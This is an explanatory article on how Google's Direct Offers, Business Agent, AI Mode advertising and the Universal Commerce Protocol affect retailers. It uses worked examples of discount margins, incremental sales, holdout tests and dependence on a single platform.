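### What Direct Offers and Business Agent bring in

Google has published no revenue figure for either tool. Any direct revenue from Business Agent would have to come from its paid version, Business Agent for Leads.

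Direct Offers almost certainly still earns very little compared with Search as a whole. It would have had to bring in about $630 million in the third quarter to supply 1% of Search revenue. At $1 a click, that is nearly 7 million clicks a day, and the format started as a US pilot with a handful of brands. For now, it is probably useful to Google as a test of what advertisers will pay for inside a conversation.

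Google hasn't published results from the pilot either. In Alphabet's *2026 Q1 Earnings Call* (2026), Schindler said only that Direct Offers were "resonating with users" and getting positive feedback from customers. He gave figures for AI Max on the same call, saying that the hotel group Hilton got a third more clicks in Europe, the Middle East and Africa for a fifth of the spend, and that Etsy saw a 10% rise in search volume. The Direct Offers pilot may have been too small to produce a good number by April, but Google would presumably have quoted a striking result if it had one.

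### A 20% offer to 100 shoppers

The cost of a Direct Offer to a retailer depends mostly on sales the retailer would have made anyway. Suppose a shop makes a $50 margin on a $100 item. If 10 of every 100 shoppers would buy the item without an offer, the shop earns $500 from them.

Now suppose all 100 see a 20% offer and click on it, at $1 a click. The margin on each sale falls to $30 and the clicks cost $100. To earn the same $500, the shop needs *n* sales, where

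30*n* − 100 = 500

so *n* = 20. Sales have to double before the shop is back where it started. If they rise by half, to 15, the shop has sold more than ever and earns $350.

The offer does much better if Google shows it only to shoppers who wouldn't buy without it. Suppose 10 of the other 90 shoppers would buy at $80 but not at $100. The table compares two ways Google's software could choose 10 people to see the offer, all of whom click and buy.

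| | Offer goes to 10 hesitant shoppers | Offer goes to 10 who would buy anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks paid for | 10 | 10 |
| Sales through the offer | 10 | 10 |
| Revenue through the offer | $800 | $800 |
| Full-price sales | 10 | 0 |
| Shop's total profit | $790 | $290 |
| Change from having no offer | +$290 | −$210 |

An ordinary ad report would include only the first three rows, which are the same in both columns. In either case, the shop would see $800 of sales for $10 of advertising and conclude that the campaign was a great success.

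Real campaigns will fall somewhere in between. The share of discounted sales that must be incremental for the shop to break even is

(discount + click cost per sale) ÷ full margin

When all 100 shoppers saw the offer, the shop paid for five clicks per sale, so the share of sales that had to be incremental to break even was ($20 + $5) ÷ $50, or half. With a margin of $80 instead of $50, the share is only 31%. With a margin of $25, every sale has to be incremental, so a retailer with margins like that should probably avoid 20% offers.

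The formula leaves out repeat business. If each new customer later brings another $25 of profit, the break-even share at a $50 margin falls from half to a third. Repeat business is the best argument for running an offer that loses money on the first order, but the shop has to check that the buyers are new and that they come back without another discount.

### The trouble with "ready to buy"

Google aims Direct Offers at people who are "ready to buy", but they may be the wrong group. An offer's value to the shop depends on how much it changes a person's chance of buying, which can be very different from how likely that person already was to buy.

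Suppose one shopper has a 90% chance of buying the $100 item at full price and a 95% chance with the discount. Another has a 10% chance at full price and a 40% chance with the discount. Software that ranks shoppers by purchase intent would choose the first for the offer. But after paying $1 for the click, the shop loses an average of $17.50 by making the offer to the first shopper, while it gains an average of $6 by making it to the second.

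Marvin's promise of "incremental conversions" suggests that Google is trying to find people like the second shopper, and the software may well be better at this than the label implies. But Google has little short-term reason to get it right, because if it charges per click, as seems likely, it earns the same $1 from either shopper. Retailers will eventually drop an offer that loses them money, but only if they can tell that it does.

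### What a holdout test would show

To find out, someone has to run a holdout test, withholding the offer at random from some of the shoppers the software has selected. The test has to use selected shoppers because people who were never going to see the offer may be quite different from them.

Suppose the software selects 2,000 people and shows the offer to half of them. Of the 1,000 who see it, 300 click and 150 buy. The other half are a holdout group who don't see the offer, and 100 of them buy at full price.

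- **With the offer:** 150 × $30 − $300 = $4,200
- **Without it:** 100 × $50 = $5,000

Sales rose by half, but the shop was $800 worse off because only 50 of the 150 sales (33%) were incremental. It needed 44% to break even.

Even this test, with 1,000 people in each group, is too small to be conclusive, because a difference of $800 could easily be due to chance. The shop would want about 4,000 people in each group to be reasonably confident in the result. Large retailers could run a test that size, but a small rug shop probably couldn't. Google, however, could pool the results of many small shops.

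A retailer can't run the test properly on its own, because Google picks the shoppers and the retailer never sees the ones who got no offer. It could switch the offer on and off in alternate weeks and compare total profit, but in a small pilot, holidays, rival sales and the weather would mostly obscure the effect. Google could build a holdout group into the format, but it doesn't appear to have announced one. A retailer with enough bargaining power should ask for this before it asks for a lower price per click.

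### What advertisers can see and switch off

When AI Mode first reached Europe, advertisers couldn't get a separate report on their ads in it, target ads to it or opt out, according to Smarter Ecommerce's *Google's AI Mode*. Google said it wanted to get the product right before adding such features. A year later, advertisers still couldn't opt out of AI Mode separately, Rijo reports. It is less clear whether Google has since added a report that covers all of AI Mode.

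A retailer that doesn't get separate figures for AI Mode can overpay for clicks there and not notice. Suppose a shop won't spend more than $15 on advertising for each sale. It buys 100 clicks in ordinary search, which bring 10 sales, and 100 in AI Mode, which bring 5. At $1 a click, each sale costs $10 in ordinary search and $20 in AI Mode. The combined report shows 15 sales from 200 clicks, or about $13 a sale, which is under the shop's limit, so it keeps buying both. Google's bidding software may reduce bids where clicks rarely lead to sales, which would help, but the shop can't check whether it does.

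Retailers can choose not to offer a discount by not entering a Direct Offer. Keeping their ordinary ads out of AI Mode is much harder, because they would have to give up Shopping and Performance Max campaigns and lose those campaigns' placements in normal search too.

### Why retailers join anyway

Retailers have decent reasons to take part, even though the lack of published results and the weak reporting can make it look foolish. A retailer with high margins can afford to give many shoppers discounts they didn't need. Pilot partners also see early how people respond to discounts in a conversation, which rivals can't learn from the outside. And AI Mode has so many users that a retailer can't assume its customers will keep shopping as they used to.

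The strongest reason for a retailer to join is that its rivals may. The example so far assumes that a shop with no offer keeps its 10 unprompted sales. If a rival's 20% offer takes 4 of those buyers, a shop that stays out earns only $300. If the shop instead makes an offer to all 100 shoppers and pays $100 for clicks, it needs 14 sales to do better than staying out, rather than the 20 it needed to break even before. With 14 sales it earns $320, still well below the $500 it earned before anyone offered a discount. Joining can therefore be the right choice even for a retailer that would be better off if the format didn't exist.

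The case for Business Agent is simpler because the unpaid version is free and only takes time to set up and correct its answers. Native checkout is also attractive to a shop whose own checkout is slow or awkward on a phone. Ulta Beauty launched native checkout in AI Mode and the Gemini app in April, and Schindler named Sephora and Macy's as further partners for UCP.

### Whether UCP requires buying ads

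The Universal Commerce Protocol doesn't require retailers to buy ads from Google, though some may suspect it does. It is an open standard that defines four roles, and advertiser isn't one of them. Alphabet says that in April, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Salesforce and Stripe joined the council that guides the protocol's technical development. The first three compete with Google to sell ads and would have little reason to support a standard that required retailers to buy Google's.

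It is very probably also wrong that retailers must advertise to use Google's native checkout. They join through Merchant Center, which is separate from Google Ads, and the checkout steps Google describes to developers don't include an ad campaign. Direct Offers does require a campaign, so a retailer that wants both the discount and the checkout has to advertise.

The suspicion has some basis. On the April call, Schindler said that Kingfisher, Target and Wayfair had signed large multi-year deals for cloud services and ads, and presented these together with their adoption of UCP. This shows that Google sells several things to the same customers, but not that it makes one a condition of another. The best counterexample would be a retailer that uses native checkout and spends nothing on Google ads. None of the well-known adopters fits, since Target and Wayfair have ads deals and Etsy uses AI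 Max, but nearly all large American retailers advertise on Google anyway.

A weaker claim is more plausible, that a shop can connect to UCP for free and still find that few people reach its buy button because paid products take up much of the space around the answer. Google says native checkout doesn't affect ranking, but that doesn't help a shop that ranks too low for people to see it.

### Depending on one company

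A rug sale can now start and finish with Google. AI Mode suggests the rug, Business Agent answers a question about whether its corners curl, Direct Offers supplies the discount and Google Pay handles the payment. Retailers have always depended on other companies for some of these steps, but few suppliers have handled all of them at once. Google also sells cloud computing to some of the same retailers. More than 30% of Google customers' spending on Search ads already goes through AI Max or Performance Max, where Google's software makes many of the decisions.

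Retailers could end up paying more per click if they depend on AI Mode for customers. In the example with 100 clicks and 20 sales, the shop earns $600 before paying for the clicks. If it could earn $500 from these shoppers without the offer, it should pay no more than $1 a click. But if the shoppers come only through AI Mode, and refusing means selling nothing, it would be willing to pay up to $6. Google wouldn't have to announce a price rise, because shops with no other route to their customers would bid up the price in an auction.

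UCP reduces a shop's technical dependence on Google, because the same connection works with other companies' agents. But if people keep asking AI Mode which rug to buy, the shop can quickly leave Google's checkout and still need Google to be found. Its best protection is to maintain other ways to reach customers, such as its own site, email list and app, and to know what a sale through each one costs.
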